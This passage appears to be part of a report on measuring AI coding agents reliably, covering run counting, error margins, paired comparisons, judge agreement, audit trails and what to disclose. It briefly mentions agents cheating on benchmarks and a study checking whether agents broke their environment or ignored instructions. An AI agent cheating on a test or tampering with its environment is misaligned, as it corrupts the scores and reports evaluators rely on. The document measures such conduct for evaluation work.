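An agent's success rate can depend heavily on how repeated runs are counted. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the model DeepSWE-preview had a mean success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks in at least one of five runs, but only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure is relevant to a user who can recognise a good patch and discard the rest, although that user pays for every attempt. The 15.5% figure is relevant to someone who lets an agent work unsupervised. A leaderboard shouldn't compare one agent's best of five runs with another's single run.

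### The margin of error

If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in one run, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

so the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that, or 9.6 points either way. The agent's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Rerunning the same 100 tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. Judging by the spread of DeepSWE-preview's ten runs, about half of the variance in its results came from chance and half from differences between tasks. If the split is the same here, five runs of each task would narrow the margin from 9.6 to about 7.4 points, and no number of reruns would bring it below 6.8.

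Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than comparing two separate scores. Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, don't affect the difference between them. If agent A alone solves $b$ tasks and agent B alone solves $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/N$ with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} .$$

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. A solves 60 and B solves 50, including 13 that only A solves and 3 that only B solves. A then leads by 10 points, with a margin of error of 7.6 points. If the agents had attempted two different sets of 100 tasks, the margin of error would be 13.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

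Even paired comparisons need many tasks. In Liu and Han's experiments, 445 tasks were enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

Picking each agent's best effort setting after seeing the results inflates its score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% at each of five settings, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as it did for DeepSWE-preview on 500 tasks. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.7 points above 60% on average, or about 3.9 points above with only 100 tasks. A competitor tested at one setting doesn't get this advantage. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the setting on other tasks, or by rerunning the best setting and publishing only the new score. They can also publish the results for every setting.

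### Human and model judges

Rule adherence and code quality often depend on a judge, whose errors add to the uncertainty. A simple agreement rate makes judges look better than they are, since two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 85% agreement between model and people on ProjDevBench's questions about broken rules corresponds to a kappa of 0.71, according to Lu and colleagues.

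People don't agree reliably either. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study of patch reviewers whose kappa was 0.31 when they worked independently and rose to between 0.53 and 0.84 when they shared written criteria.

A model judge's reliability depends on what it is asked to check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 cases. The models agreed well with the people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had kept the environment intact. They agreed with them less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything the agent did through a long log.

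An evaluator can measure how often a judge is wrong by giving it submissions of known quality. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 agent patches for Django that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stronger tests and their own review. Three Claude models then judged every patch.

| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, low effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
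|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 2 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 2 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. If it made these errors at the same rates for two agents, a true difference of 10 points between them would be measured as about 5. Some of the accepted patches may have been correct, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checks. The researchers had already changed 11 of the 90 original labels after reviewing them.

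A judge's consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are correct. Opus gave the same verdict both times on all 20 patches that it reviewed twice. In *SWE Atlas*, a model graded 510 items five times each and gave the same grade every time for 99.2% of them.

Judges should also not know which agent wrote a submission or what verdict the evaluator expects. Shen and colleagues withheld the hidden tests, the human fix and the agent's messages, but they couldn't remove what the judge had learned in training. When recall of the human fix seemed to decide Opus's verdict, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise, though the patches in those cases may have been harder to judge.

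An agent may also follow a rule only because it would have acted that way anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) identified rules that go against models' default behavior. All 12 models scored lower on these rules than on the full set, by 5.8 points on average. Evaluators can check for coincidental compliance by running some tasks without stating the rule.

### Audit trails

Readers can't judge most of these problems from a score alone. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra argues that companies buy tools based on these scores without knowing that a model may have seen some tasks in training or that the tests may require things the task text never mentions. OpenAI withdrew its support from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro after audits, but didn't publish which tasks had which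 faults.

Ganhotra wants every score to come with:

- a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- the unstated details that the tests require;
- the steps taken against leaked solutions;
- the remaining uncertainty;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

The same would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without saying what the tasks were or how it checked them.

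This record mainly covers the benchmark, so it wouldn't show that two agents had different memory limits. *Position* (2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks, proposes that leaderboards also require the model, harness version, task version and an identifier for the exact environment. Some leaderboards already publish more than a score. Artificial Analysis, for example, reports how often each agent refused a task on safety grounds and how often an attempt scored zero because the agent cheated.

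An audit trail could expose private tasks. Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private, and publishing every unstated requirement would reveal much of their content. Cognition could still publish how many tasks it rejected and how often its reviewers agreed, and let an outside auditor inspect the rest in confidence, though readers would then have to trust the auditor. Keeping tasks private makes leaks less likely but faults harder to find, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro only because its tasks were public.

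Another objection to an audit is its cost. Dan and colleagues' engineers needed 404 hours for 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $40,000. For comparison, running GPT-6 Astra once on the 77 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost about $31,000, and an audit serves every model tested on the same version of the benchmark. A group that can't afford a full audit could get a rough estimate by reviewing a random sample. If 15 of 50 sampled tasks are faulty, the share in the whole benchmark is probably between 17% and 43%.

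Audits can also be wrong. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro disagreed about how many tasks were faulty. That is a reason to publish the verdict on each task, so that others can dispute it.

### What to report

An evaluator should state the conditions once for the whole comparison: the model and harness versions, prompts, effort settings, permissions, machine limits, time cap, benchmark version and dates. The table lists what else each measure needs.

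| Measure | Unit | Runs it covers | Uncertainty | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional success | % of attempted tasks | All, including timeouts | 95% interval over tasks; paired interval for differences | Runs per task; excluded trials; known faulty tasks |
| At least one, or all, of $k$ runs | % of tasks | All runs of each task | 95% interval over tasks | $k$ and the total number of runs |
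| Intermediate checks | % of checks | All; missing work counts as failed | Interval over tasks, because checks fail together | Checks per task and their weights |
| Rule adherence | % of applicable rules; % of tasks solved with every rule obeyed | All | Interval over tasks, plus the judge's error rates | Rules, judge, blinding and unclear cases |
| Output bloat | Unneeded blocks and files per task | Successful runs on tasks that both agents solved | Paired interval over those tasks | Number of shared tasks; how added tests count |
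| Runtime | Minutes per task | All, including failures | Median and spread | What the clock includes; trials run in parallel |
| Cost | Dollars per task and per solved task | All, including failures | Median and spread; interval for the mean | Tokens of each type; date of the prices |
| Composite score | Points | The same runs as its parts | Interval from resampling the tasks | Formula, weights and every part |
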